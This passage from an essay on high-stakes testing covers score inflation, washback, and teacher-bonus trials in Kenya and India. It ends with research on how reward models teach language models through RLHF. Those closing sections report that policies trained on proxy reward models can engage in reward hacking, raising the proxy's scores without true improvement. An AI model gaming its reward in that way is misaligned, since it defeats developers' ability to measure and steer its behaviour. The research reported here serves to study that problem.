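By early 1998, Education Week reported, the state's own reviewers had written in a draft that they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless the state changed its system. The change would have made teachers wait at least two years for their reward money. The draft did not call for scrapping KIRIS, and state officials described it as generally supportive.

Later evidence suggests that Kentucky's pupils did learn to read better. The state's fourth-grade NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, but the exclusion of some pupils with disabilities from the 1998 assessment raised doubts about the increase. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's reading test, and concluded that the gains were as large as officials had first reported.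 This finding doesn't explain the mismatch of 1992 to 1994, since it covers different years. It also doesn't show that KIRIS caused the improvement, because Kentucky was reforming its whole school system at the same time. The finding is compatible with KIRIS having exaggerated progress while also encouraging some useful teaching.

### The gap since 2009

Individual cases might be unusual, and researchers may have chosen to study states with suspiciously large gains. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) makes a much broader comparison of two-year changes on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024. It excludes the pandemic interval from 2019 to 2022 and cases in which a state changed its test or pass marks, leaving 628 matched pairs of trends in reading and mathematics.

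On average, scores rose by 0.046 standard deviations per two-year period on state tests and fell by 0.005 on NAEP, a difference of about 0.05. On average, then, none of the improvement on state tests appeared on NAEP. Earlier studies had found a difference of about 0.08, in four states in the 1990s and in 26 states from 2003 to 2005. A difference of 0.05 is small compared with the discrepancies in Texas and Kentucky, but it would add up to 0.25 over ten years if a state kept the same test and the difference stayed constant.

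Still, the state results were useful, because states that improved more on their own tests tended to improve more on NAEP as well. Reardon and colleagues estimate that the two sets of trends, which both include a good deal of random error, would correlate between 0.74 and 0.83 without it. An official could do better by subtracting the usual excess from a state's gain and shrinking the result towards the average than by ignoring the state test.

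The same study shows that an audit with NAEP has limited statistical power for any one state. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, so the typical error in a two-year change is about 0.047 standard deviations, nearly as large as the average discrepancy. A single comparison therefore can't show whether a state has the usual amount of inflation or none. The discrepancies in Texas and Kentucky were large enough to stand out, but smaller ones may be detectable only when researchers combine many states or years.

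*Two Watches* does not say what causes the discrepancy. We would expect it from coaching, but also from state tests that pick up real learning of the state curriculum. The old test in the Koretz district was more informative because the district had recently treated it as a proper measure of what its pupils should know. Similar evidence would be easier to get if states planned for it. The chapter on accountability in *Educational Measurement* (2026) argues that test developers should anticipate from the start that scores will be used to judge schools, and try to document and prevent the distortions this can cause. It criticises the habit of validating scores for individual pupils first and leaving accountability to whoever uses the scores later.

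### What teachers did in class

An 18-month study by Rottenberg and Smith (1990) may help explain inflated scores. According to Shepard, they found that elementary teachers had given up real books, writing and long projects because of external tests. The teachers filled all the available time with recognising words, doing arithmetic, and spotting errors in spelling, punctuation and usage. This is mostly what Koretz and Béguin call reallocation.

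Rottenberg and Smith also found that testing changed the teachers, who felt ashamed of low scores even when they knew that poverty had affected the results or that the test did not match what they were trying to teach. Over time, fitting lessons to the test narrowed their teaching methods and their idea of what they ought to teach. No audit test would have detected these effects, though they could harm pupils for years after the test is gone.

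Long observation lets researchers see details that teachers might not think to mention in a questionnaire. But an observer who arrives after a test is introduced can't watch the lessons it replaced, and intensive studies can include only a few schools. Surveys reach more teachers but depend on what teachers report. In a survey that Shepard cites, 68 per cent of teachers in high-stakes districts said they prepared pupils for tests regularly throughout the year. One teacher wrote that practice tests had used up time she wanted for a different way of teaching reading.

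Teachers who object to a test may exaggerate the harm it does. In a study by Hatch and Freeman (1988), which Shepard also cites, 67 per cent of teachers reported considerable distress because the methods they had to use conflicted with their training and beliefs. Their distress may be justified, but it also gives them a reason to blame the test. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, concedes that teachers' reports won't convince officials who think teachers are resisting accountability, and treats independent measures of achievement as more compelling. Kentucky's teachers are more credible when they say that much of the early gain did not come from better knowledge or skills, because larger gains made their schools look good.

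### Tying the changes to the test

Messick required evidence that a change in teaching came from the test. Shepard reports that teaching narrowed more where political pressure on scores was greater, and that poorer schools and districts spent more time on test preparation. We would expect the link with pressure if tests caused the narrowing, but it is not conclusive, because places under heavy pressure also tend to have low scores and may have taught basic skills more narrowly anyway.

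Kentucky's testing schedule allowed a better comparison because the state tested different subjects in different grades. Stecher, Barron and colleagues (1998), in *The Effects of Standards-Based Assessment on Classroom Practices*, surveyed teachers of mathematics in grades 5 and 8 and teachers of writing in grades 4 and 7. In a related paper on the schedule, Stecher and Barron reported that elementary teachers spent more time on a subject in the grade where the state tested it than in the neighbouring grade. Fourth and fifth graders don't differ enough to explain this, and the schools and their communities are the same, so the schedule is a much more likely cause than a general change in ideas about teaching. This is good evidence that testing shifted time between subjects, but it doesn't show whether pupils became better or worse at any subject over the two years.

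Researchers on language testing had meanwhile begun to ask what exactly they meant by washback. Charles Alderson and Dianne Wall (1993), in *Does washback exist?*, argued that people had largely assumed its existence, and that too few researchers had gone into classrooms to check. They set out fifteen hypotheses that the single word had covered:

- A test influences teaching, and it influences learning. (Two hypotheses.)
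- It influences what teachers teach and how they teach it, and what learners learn and how they learn it. (Four.)
- It influences the rate and order of teaching and of learning, and also their degree and depth. (Four.)
- It influences attitudes to teaching and learning. (One.)
- Tests with important consequences have washback, and tests without them have none. (Two.)
- Washback affects all teachers and learners, or it affects some but not others. (Two.)

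These hypotheses call for different evidence. Rottenberg and Smith's observations bear mainly on what teachers teach. A researcher could confirm those observations and still not know whether pupils learned anything different, since pupils may ignore a lesson or learn the missing material at home. The distinction between what teachers teach and how they teach it also matters to Frederiksen and Collins, who wanted tests to improve instruction as well as the choice of topics.

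### A new examination in Sri Lanka

Wall and Alderson tested some of these ideas in Sri Lanka, which had introduced a new school-leaving examination in English in the late 1980s. The examination was meant to support new textbooks in which pupils used English for practical purposes, such as reading a notice or writing a message. This was a promising case for finding out whether test design alone could reform teaching, because the stakes were high and the examination and the textbooks had the same aims.

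Observers visited classrooms repeatedly over about two years. They found that the examination affected the content of lessons, especially as it drew near, when teachers turned from the textbook to past papers and similar exercises. Teachers tended to neglect listening and speaking, which it did not test. The examination also influenced the tests that teachers wrote for their own classes. But Wall and Alderson found no evidence that it had changed how teachers taught. A teacher might use one of the new reading passages and still go through it line by line, explaining every word.

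The researchers could not tell why just from watching lessons, because a reading exercise looks the same whether the teacher chose it for the examination or because it was next in the book. They also had to talk to teachers. Many teachers had not understood the approach behind the textbooks or did not have enough training to use it. They could see from the examination what kinds of task their pupils would face, but not how to help them improve at those tasks.

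The Sri Lankan study suggests that an examination with well-chosen tasks may change only what teachers cover, which is a problem for the hope that schools will naturally adapt to a good test in desirable ways. Frederiksen and Collins partly anticipated this problem, since their design included training people to assess work with published examples and criteria. The Sri Lankan examination had no such system on any scale, so the study doesn't refute their proposal. Observing teachers could not show whether pupils' English improved.

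### Performance assessment in Maryland

In the 1990s, Maryland judged its schools with a test consisting entirely of performance tasks. Pupils might carry out a small investigation, read several texts about a topic and write about what they had found. The state used matrix sampling, as Linn, Baker and Dunbar had recommended. Suzanne Lane, Carol Parke and Clement Stone studied the test's consequences by asking teachers, principals and pupils about their work and by collecting examples of classroom tasks. They also related teachers' answers to changes in schools' scores.

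Many teachers reported that they now asked pupils to explain their reasoning and to solve longer problems. In several subjects, schools whose teachers reported more of this teaching also tended to have higher scores or larger gains on the state test. Supporters of performance assessment would hope to see this link between teaching and results, which most washback studies don't examine. It also suggests that some teachers responded to the new tasks with something better than drill.

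Yet the results came from the same test that teachers were preparing pupils for. If a school has pupils explain their reasoning every week and gains five points, the pupils may reason better, or they may have learned what Maryland's markers liked to see in an explanation. Teachers would truthfully report more explaining in either case. The classroom tasks the researchers collected can show whether teachers were actually setting longer problems, but not which of these two things the pupils learned.

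An audit test of reasoning in an unfamiliar format would have helped to separate these possibilities. But schools with energetic principals might both teach better and adopt the new tasks sooner, so a link between the tasks and the audit scores would not show that the state's test had caused the learning. To show that, the researchers would also have needed a comparison with similar schools that did not have to prepare for the test.

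## Experiments in education: changing the test and measuring what is learned

An experiment can supply the comparison group that Maryland's researchers lacked. Even without one, it helps if the test changed on a known date and the rest of the course stayed the same.

### A wartime gunnery school

In his 1984 article, Norman Frederiksen described his work on tests for the US Navy during the Second World War. At a school for gunner's mates, the sailors who look after a ship's guns, instructors lectured and then set written examinations on the lectures and manuals. The best predictors of grades were therefore tests of reading and verbal ability, even though the job was mechanical. The psychologists introduced practical tests that required students to dismantle, adjust and repair guns. Instructors complained that these were too hard, and at first the students did badly. Although nobody had told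 the school to change its teaching, the instructors then moved out the chairs and the lectern, brought in more guns and let the students practise, and scores rose.

This is weak evidence. It comes from one school with no comparison group, and Frederiksen, who reported it, was involved in the tests. Coaching would also raise scores on a new test. Frederiksen added that mechanical aptitude now predicted grades better and verbal ability predicted them worse, but this could have happened without any change in teaching, because the grades now came from a mechanical test.

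The best evidence that the test affected the teaching is that the instructors rearranged their classroom soon after the test changed, and it is hard to think of another reason for it. Whether the students learned more depends on how closely the test matched the job. A sailor who has practised replacing a worn part for the test can presumably replace it at sea, so the gain was probably real for the repairs on the test, though perhaps not for others. The instructors also had an advantage over the English teachers in Sri Lanka, since they already knew how to do what the new test required.

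### Medical students between ward and library

Newble and Jaeger (1983), in *The Effect of Assessments and Examinations on the Learning of Medical Students*, describe two successive changes of test at an Australian medical school. The school had replaced its final clinical examination with ratings by the doctors who supervised students on the wards, hoping that students would spend more time with patients. But supervisors failed hardly anyone, so students saw the written examination as the greater threat and spent more time in the library. The school then introduced a new practical examination of clinical skills, and students reported going back to the wards.

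Ward ratings are about as direct as assessment can be, yet they drew students away from patients because effort barely affected the result. Suppose 99 students in 100 pass the ward rating whatever they do, while an extra week of reading cuts the risk of failing the written paper from 10 per cent to 6. An anxious student will spend that week reading rather than with patients. In the formal models, the ward rating measures the right activities but gives almost no reward for doing more of them.

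The students' return makes the evidence stronger than a single before-and-after comparison would, because a coincidental cause would have had to come and go with the examinations. However, Newble and Jaeger relied on students' own accounts of their studying, and they measured where students spent their time rather than how well they later treated patients.

Al Kadri's (2012) review, *Exploring assessment factors contributing to students study strategies*, notes that people had come to treat Newble's claim that assessment steers learning as well proven. The review finds that formative assessment, which gives students feedback, probably encourages them to look for meaning, while summative assessment, which decides their grades, probably encourages them to memorise. But it calls these effects "not definite" and says that researchers had investigated few of the factors that might explain them.

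### Prizes for Kenyan teachers

Randomised trials provide the missing comparison group. The two described here changed the stakes of a test but not its design, so they show what happens when teachers work harder to raise scores on a given test, but not whether a different kind of test would have been a better target.

*Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2008) reports a trial in 100 rural primary schools in western Kenya. In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity, International Child Support (ICS), offered prizes to teachers in 50 of the schools, chosen at random. The prizes depended on the school's average score in the district examinations for grades 4 to 8. Each year, 24 of the 50 schools could win, either for high scores or for improvement. Every eligible teacher at a winning school received a prize, ranging from bed linen worth about $26 to a suit worth about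 $51, or between 21 and 43 per cent of a month's salary.

Pupils also took two sets of examinations that earned no prizes. These were the national leaving examination at the end of grade 8, which determines who goes to which secondary school, and tests that ICS wrote for the research. The table shows the difference between prize schools and the others, in standard deviations.

| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000, after the prizes ended |
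|---|---|---|---|
| District examinations (rewarded) | −0.04 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| National leaving examination | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| ICS tests | 0.09 | 0.08 | too few schools |

The leaving examination earned no prizes, yet the estimated gains on it were at least as large as those on the district examinations, which did. The district examinations are meant to resemble the leaving examination, and people call them "mocks", so preparation carried over from one to the other, much as it did between similar tests in Koretz's district. The ICS tests are a better audit because by 1999 their format was different, and pupils mostly filled in blanks instead of choosing among options. When Glewwe and colleagues compared changes among pupils who also had scores from before the trial, the gain in 1999 was 0.14 on the district examinations and 0.02 on the ICS tests.

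That looks like nearly pure score inflation, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the 0.02 runs from about −0.11 to 0.14, so its upper end only just reaches the gain on the rewarded examination. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that pupils learned more, though Glewwe and colleagues say they can't rule out some learning.

The teachers' behavior makes the pessimistic reading more plausible. Researchers made unannounced visits and found that teachers in prize schools were absent as often as other teachers, about a fifth of the time. They set no more homework, and observers saw no difference in how they taught. But they held more of the preparation sessions that Kenyan schools run in the evenings and holidays, where pupils often go over old exam papers. By 1999 a class in a prize school was 7.4 percentage points more likely to have such sessions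 in any given period.

Pupils in the prize schools seem to have learned some test-taking technique. The 1999 ICS English test had 4 multiple-choice questions among 74 hard ones. These pupils did relatively better on those four than on the rest, which fits with advice never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. They were also less likely to get all of the last ten questions wrong, probably because more of them reached the end.

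In interviews, 75 per cent of teachers said the programme had led them to set more homework, but pupils were no more likely to say they had been given any the day before. Of the same teachers, 88 per cent reported more preparation sessions, and school records support this. The mismatch on homework is a reason to be careful with the surveys of teachers in Kentucky and Maryland, even where teachers had no obvious motive to mislead.

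ICS also designed the prizes to stop schools from keeping weak pupils away from the exams. It gave any absent pupil a mark of 15 on each multiple-choice paper, while a pupil who guessed every answer would average 25. Each extra pupil who turned up and guessed therefore added an average of 10 marks per paper to the school's total. In 1999, participation in the district exams was more than 11 percentage points higher in prize schools, enough to raise a school's average by about 1.1 marks if all the extra pupils guessed. According to *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010), the published version of the study, most of the gains were in measures that counted towards the prizes.

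### Bonuses in Andhra Pradesh

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, got a much more encouraging result from a larger trial, which began in 2005 and covered 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus for their own pupils' progress in mathematics and Telugu, the local language. In another 100, all the teachers shared equally in a bonus for the school's average progress. Pupils in the remaining 100 took the same tests, but their teachers could not earn a bonus.

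In the first year the bonus, in rupees, was

bonus = 500 × (gain − 5) if the gain was above 5, and otherwise 0,

where the gain is the rise in the average score in percentage points. A class that improved by 12 points earned its teacher 3,500 rupees, when a typical monthly salary was about 8,000. The deduction of 5 allowed for what pupils had forgotten over the summer before the opening test, and it disappeared in the second year. Because every extra point paid the same amount, a teacher had no reason to concentrate on pupils near some pass mark. Outside teams gave the tests, checked who was sitting them and took the papers away to be marked the same day.

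Pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.15 standard deviations after one year and 0.22 after two. A gain of 0.22 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The lead was 0.27 in mathematics and 0.17 in Telugu.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman checked in several ways whether this was learning. About 70 per cent of the questions were "mechanical", resembling the exercises in the textbook. The rest were "conceptual" and tested the same knowledge in an unfamiliar form. If the textbook only has exercises like 34 + 27, a conceptual question might be "What must be added to 34 to make 61?" Pupils in bonus schools did better on both kinds, by similar amounts. They also did better on questions that had never appeared in an earlier test, and on questions where they had to produce an answer. The only sign of better test-taking technique was in Telugu in the second year, where their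 lead was 4.2 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 2.7 on the others.

In an earlier version of *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2009) took the gains on conceptual questions as a sign that pupils had actually learned more. These questions were worth including because they resemble the "unfamiliar particulars" that Koretz wanted pupils to cope with. But they were part of the rewarded tests. By the second year, teachers had seen several of these tests and could have prepared pupils for questions that looked odd.

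The results in science and social studies are better evidence, because no bonus depended on them and in the first year schools heard about these tests only a week in advance. After two years, pupils in bonus schools were ahead by 0.11 standard deviations in science and 0.18 in social studies. Pupils who had improved more than expected in mathematics and Telugu also did better in these subjects, and once the analysis accounted for that, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference. So the pupils probably did better in science because they could read the questions and write answers better, not because teachers had taught the subject differently. Strictly speaking, the effect of reading and writing skills on science scores is construct-irrelevant variance, but it also makes the science test a useful check on the pupils' reading.

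Teachers in the bonus schools came to work no more often than the others, but they taught more when they were there. The bonuses were also more cost-effective than extra resources. Schools that received an additional teacher or a grant for materials gained about 0.08 standard deviations over the two years, and the bonuses cost around 25 per cent less than those resources.

The effect persisted, at least while the payments continued. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011), a working draft, followed the schools for five years. Pupils who spent all of primary school under the individual teacher bonuses ended 0.54 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.35 ahead in language.

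### Why the two trials differ

One could have predicted the Indian trial's success from the Holmstrom and Milgrom model. Muralidharan and Sundararaman argue that if teachers make little effort without a bonus, a bonus has little good teaching to displace. They cite a survey in which a quarter of Indian teachers were absent on any day and fewer than half were teaching. They also note that ordinary lessons in India already centre on examinations, so drill may not be much worse than what it replaces. But both points apply to Kenya, where teachers missed a fifth of their days and taught largely by rote. The model therefore explains why a bonus might work in India, but not why one did so little in Kenya.

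The form of the reward probably matters more. An Indian teacher with an individual bonus was paid for every point her own pupils gained, while a Kenyan teacher's reward depended on her school's average beating that of other schools. The Indian trial also tested shared bonuses. After two years, individual bonuses had produced a gain of 0.28 standard deviations and shared bonuses a gain of 0.15, which is very close to the Kenyan gain of 0.14 on the rewarded examination. This suggests that shared rewards are weaker, but it does not explain why the Kenyan gain hardly showed on a different test.

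Teachers' expectations may be part of the answer. The Kenyan schools first heard that there was money for only one year, while the Indian schools heard that the programme would probably continue. In India, each year's final score also became the next year's starting point, so a teacher whose pupils forgot what they had crammed would have to make up the loss before earning anything. Extra sessions on old papers therefore make more sense for a teacher who expects one competition than for one who expects several.

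The tests differed too. The Kenyan prizes depended on official examinations that were almost entirely multiple-choice. In India, a testing firm wrote new papers for the trial, and most of the questions required pupils to produce an answer. Frederiksen and Collins would expect the Indian tests to lead to better teaching, and perhaps they did. But the trials also differed in country, grades, money and much else, so comparing them gives no better evidence than the observational studies. The gap in results may also be smaller than it looks, because the Kenyan trial had a third as many schools and its results are compatible with a modest gain in learning.

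The disappearance of the Kenyan gains in 2000 is ambiguous as well. Glewwe and colleagues take it as strong support for the view that teachers had worked to raise short-term scores. Muralidharan and Sundararaman reply that the effects of nearly all educational programmes shrink after they stop, including programmes that taught something. Bonuses also do not always raise scores. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite two American trials, in New York and Tennessee, that found no effect on learning.

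### Performance assessment in ordinary lessons

In *Effects of Introducing Classroom Performance Assessments on Student Learning*, Shepard and colleagues (1996) changed the kind of assessment and left the stakes low. For a school year, researchers met regularly with third-grade teachers in three schools and helped them use performance tasks in reading and mathematics. The researchers measured learning with tasks from Maryland's state assessment, which these schools did not normally take, and compared the results with those of similar schools in the same district. Reading did not improve, and mathematics improved only slightly.

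Several of the researchers favoured performance assessment, which makes the disappointing result more believable. The study is also close to what Frederiksen and Collins proposed, since teachers received a lot of help in learning to assess. Perhaps one year was too short for teachers who were still learning the method. But the study can't separate the effect of the new tasks from that of the researchers' help, so even large gains might have come partly from the meetings. No teacher had to raise a score, so the study also leaves out the pressure that systemic validity is supposed to put to good use.

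### Removing the score from a medical examination

The United States has since lowered the stakes of a major test without changing its questions. Step 1 of the medical licensing examination, which most American students take about halfway through medical school, is a multiple-choice test of basic medical science. Hospitals used the three-digit score to choose among applicants for specialist training, so students had reason to keep cramming long after they were sure of passing. Since 26 January 2022, Step 1 results have been reported only as pass or fail.

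This should mainly affect students well above the pass mark. A student who would have scored 225 and wanted 245 can now stop studying, while a student who might fail has as much to lose as before. The most widely available figure is the pass rate, which mainly reflects students near the pass mark. It nevertheless fell from 96 per cent in 2021 to 93 per cent in 2022 among first-time candidates from MD-granting medical schools in the United States and Canada, according to the examination's published statistics.

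Part of that three-point fall in the pass rate came from a rise in the pass mark, from 194 to 196, on the same day. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 20, and 4 per cent of candidates would have failed under the old mark, about 5 per cent would fail under the new one, which accounts for one of the three points. The rest may reflect students who aimed for a bare pass and missed, but the pandemic may also have contributed, because these students took their basic science courses during it.

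Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, a later examination, still has a numerical score that hospitals want to see, so students have a reason to move their cramming there. This makes it a poor audit test, because a rise in scores could mean that students spent the time they saved on patients, or only that they used different practice questions. A medical school could learn more if it had given the same low-stakes science test before and after 2022. Hospitals could also learn more by comparing supervisors' ratings of new doctors, but most students who took Step 1 in spring 2022 graduated in 2024 and had done only about two years of specialist training by 2026.

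### Changing the format alone

In laboratory experiments, psychologists have varied the format of a test while holding almost everything else constant. *Test-enhanced learning in medical education* reports that people remember material better after repeated tests than after repeated study. Short-answer questions help more than multiple-choice ones, because people have to retrieve the answer instead of recognising it, and feedback increases the benefit. This is good evidence that a test's format can affect learning. However, people in these experiments learn by taking the test, whereas washback comes from expecting one, often for months and with something at stake.

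A teacher could study how students' expectations of a test affect what they learn by telling half of a class to prepare for an essay and the other half to prepare for multiple choice, then giving everyone both tests. Students who expect multiple choice seem to cover more of a course, but in smaller pieces. Which is better depends on the skill. A few weeks of revision by a student who knows how to study is also very different from a school system adapting to a test.

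In education experiments, economists have mostly varied the payment for test scores. *Pay by Design*, for instance, compares ways of turning pupils' scores into teachers' bonuses. A ministry can learn how to pay for scores from such work, but it still has to decide what the test should contain.

The Indian trial comes closest to meeting Frederiksen and Collins's standard for systemic validity. Schools with and without bonuses took the same tests, so the difference between them shows the effect of rewarding those scores, and some of the gains were in areas that earned no bonus. The Kenyan trial had the same kind of design but found no convincing benefit. The gunnery school changed the test format but had no comparison group. Newble and Jaeger measured study habits rather than learning, and Shepard and colleagues attached no stakes to their tests.

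None of these studies tests the further claim that direct tests with published criteria are better to teach towards than cheap indirect ones. An experiment on that claim would have to keep the payment the same and change the test. A ministry could offer 100 schools a bonus for grammar scores, another 100 the same bonus for essay marks, and a third 100 nothing. After two years, pupils in all 300 schools would take both tests and do a task no one had prepared them for, such as revising a muddled letter.

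Such a trial would need to be large. Muralidharan and Sundararaman compared individual and shared bonuses in 100 schools each, and a difference of 0.13 standard deviations fell just short of significance at the usual 5 per cent level. With the same precision, a trial of two test formats would have at least a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference only if it was about 0.19 standard deviations or more, which is nearly as large as the whole effect of the bonuses. To detect a difference half that size, the ministry would need about four times as many schools.

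## Reward models: accuracy and what they teach

A trial of two test formats would need hundreds of schools, but a developer can make a similar comparison with copies of a single language model. Researchers have compared reward models this way, using them to train the copies through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Researchers mostly judge reward models by accuracy, the share of output pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. Like comparing grammar scores with essay marks, this checks the scores but not what happens when someone works to raise them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) questioned whether accuracy is enough. It found that among the best reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, an early accuracy benchmark, correlated with worse policies after training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offered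 a mathematical explanation of how this can happen.

### Order and separation

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it orders outputs. If output A is better than output B, the model gets the pair right whether it scores A higher by 0.9 or by 0.001. The size of the difference matters in training, because the algorithm uses how far each output's score lies above or below the average. If all the sampled outputs score almost the same, the training signal is weak, even if their order is right. Medical students had a similar problem with ward ratings that nearly everyone passed.

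Razin and colleagues measure separation by reward variance. For a given prompt, this is the variance of the rewards when outputs are drawn from the policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two outputs drawn independently:

Var = ½ · average of (*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))².

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because outputs that the policy rarely produces hardly affect it. The same reward model can therefore have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

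Suppose a policy is asked to write to the council about the playing field and can produce only four letters. Two invented reward models, "spread" and "bunched", score them as follows.

| Letter | Chance that the policy writes it | True mark out of 10 | Spread | Bunched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 33% | 7 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| C | 33% | 5 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| D | 33% | 3 | 0 | 0 |

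Both reward models order all six pairs correctly, so both are 100 per cent accurate. But the reward variance is 0.109 for spread and 0.0098 for bunched, because bunched separates only letter A from the rest, and the policy almost never writes A.

To see what this does to training, assume that the policy has one adjustable number for each letter, and that a letter becomes more likely as its number rises. Training with exact gradients changes each number at the rate *π*(*y*)(*r*(*y*) − *r̄*), where *π*(*y*) is the chance of the letter and *r̄* is the average reward. If *m* is the true mark and *m̄* its average, the average true mark rises at the rate

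Σ *π*(*y*)² (*r*(*y*) − *r̄*)(*m*(*y*) − *m̄*).

At the start of training, this is 0.175 with spread and 0.0049 with bunched, so the policy improves about 36 times as fast with spread.

Even an inaccurate reward model can beat bunched for a while. Suppose one gives B 0.8, C 0.5, D 0.1 and A 0. It ranks only three of the six pairs correctly, but the average mark initially rises at a rate of 0.152, about 31 times as fast as with bunched. The policy ends up always writing B, however, so its average mark stops at 7. With bunched, it would learn to write A and earn 9 if it were trained for long enough.

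How spread and bunched compare depends on the policy. If a better policy writes A 49 per cent of the time and each of the other letters 17 per cent, the variance is 0.144 for spread and 0.245 for bunched. The average mark now rises about a third faster with bunched.

### What the theorems prove

The main theorem in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* concerns the time that training takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. If *V* is the reward variance for the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts, this time is at least

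constant × *V*^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own scores. In outline, a low variance keeps both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so training can't quickly move the policy somewhere steeper. However, the theorem gives only a minimum time, so a high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress, or progress in the right direction.

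Razin and colleagues then prove that, for any initial policy, some perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while some almost completely inaccurate one raises it fast. The inaccurate one scores a single very good output far above all the others and can put the others in the wrong order. With *n* possible outputs, its accuracy is at most 2/*n*. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well and others badly, so the result doesn't mean that accuracy makes reward models worse. Another theorem generalises the example's change of policy, showing that two reward models can each be much better than the other for some initial policies.

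The last two results assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible output, as in the example. A tabular policy can't learn anything about one letter from the reward for a similar letter. The proofs therefore leave out transfer, which developers rely on when a model has to handle prompts that weren't in its training data. The theorem about minimum time covers ordinary language models, but all three results assume extremely small training steps and exact gradients rather than estimates from samples.

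Multiplying all the rewards by ten raises their variance a hundredfold, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that scaling did not change the pattern of their results. They point out that when the variance is low, chance differences between samples may dominate the estimated gradient, and larger rewards would amplify these too. In the principal-agent models, by contrast, a ministry could make up for a low weight on useful work by paying more per point.

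### Training with more and less accurate reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained copies of Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models to imitate ArmoRM's choices. The share of training pairs taken from the policy's own outputs ranged from none to all, and the rest came from an existing collection. The sixth reward model was ArmoRM itself with its scores divided by a thousand on half the prompts, which kept the outputs for each prompt in the same order and so kept the accuracy perfect.

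Training with the sixth reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones, which ranked outputs worse. The likely cause is the small differences between its scores. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across reward models, because the researchers deliberately reduced those differences without changing the ranking.

They also calculated how well several properties of the six reward models correlated with the gain in true reward after the first epoch, or stage, of training. They repeated the experiment in three other settings with a smaller policy. "Combined" in the table is the average of reward variance and overall accuracy.

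| Setting | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other outputs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first trained on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, another model in place of ArmoRM | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |

The correlation of 0.83 for variance is the highest of the four, but each figure comes from only six reward models. In the Pythia-2.8B setting, the five trained reward models rank in the same order on variance as on accuracy for the policy's own outputs, so accuracy looks unhelpful there mostly because of the artificial sixth model. In the setting with the weakest correlations, Razin and colleagues suggest that the reward models were too alike in variance for it to predict much. The table supports using variance together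 with accuracy, but not replacing accuracy with variance.

ArmoRM had a lower variance for Pythia-2.8B than any of the five trained reward models, 0.256 against 0.314 to 0.630. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of these proxies raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. Over longer training, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse because of reward hacking. A developer who stops early may therefore do best with a proxy that would be a poor choice for a longer run. Policies trained on more accurate reward models had also usually changed less from the initial policy at a given level of true reward, so they may have kept more of their other abilities.

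A reward model's measured accuracy depends on whose outputs researchers test it on. Of the five reward models, the one trained without any of the policy's own outputs was the most accurate on outputs from elsewhere (76 per cent) but the least accurate on the policy's own (59 per cent). Reward models of this kind worked badly and tended to cause reward hacking. A public benchmark can also overrate them, because it has to use a fixed collection of outputs.

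Another set of experiments used four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to train several policies of roughly 1 to 3 billion. Different policies did best with different reward models. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy in the main comparison. Policies trained on it improved the most by its own scores, but their true reward did not rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate.

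### Errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving several of the same researchers, examines which outputs gain probability during training. In the example, spread scores letter A above letter B, but the initial policy writes B 33 times as often, so B's number initially rises 22 times as fast as A's. The policy can settle on B and stay there for a long time, because the rewards hardly vary once it writes almost nothing else.

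A reward model that wrongly gave B a low score could prevent this. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that this kind of error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time. In their simulations, the best output earned a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. The policy got stuck on the mediocre output, but when they lowered that output's reward to −1, the policy went straight to the best one. They also show that some errors hardly matter, such as a wrong score for an output the policy almost never produces. Ordinary accuracy counts all these errors equally.

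The same theory applies to when to give partial credit. The researchers trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave one point for meeting both and nothing otherwise. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, however, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. This can happen because a model that never meets both constraints always scores zero and has nothing to learn from.

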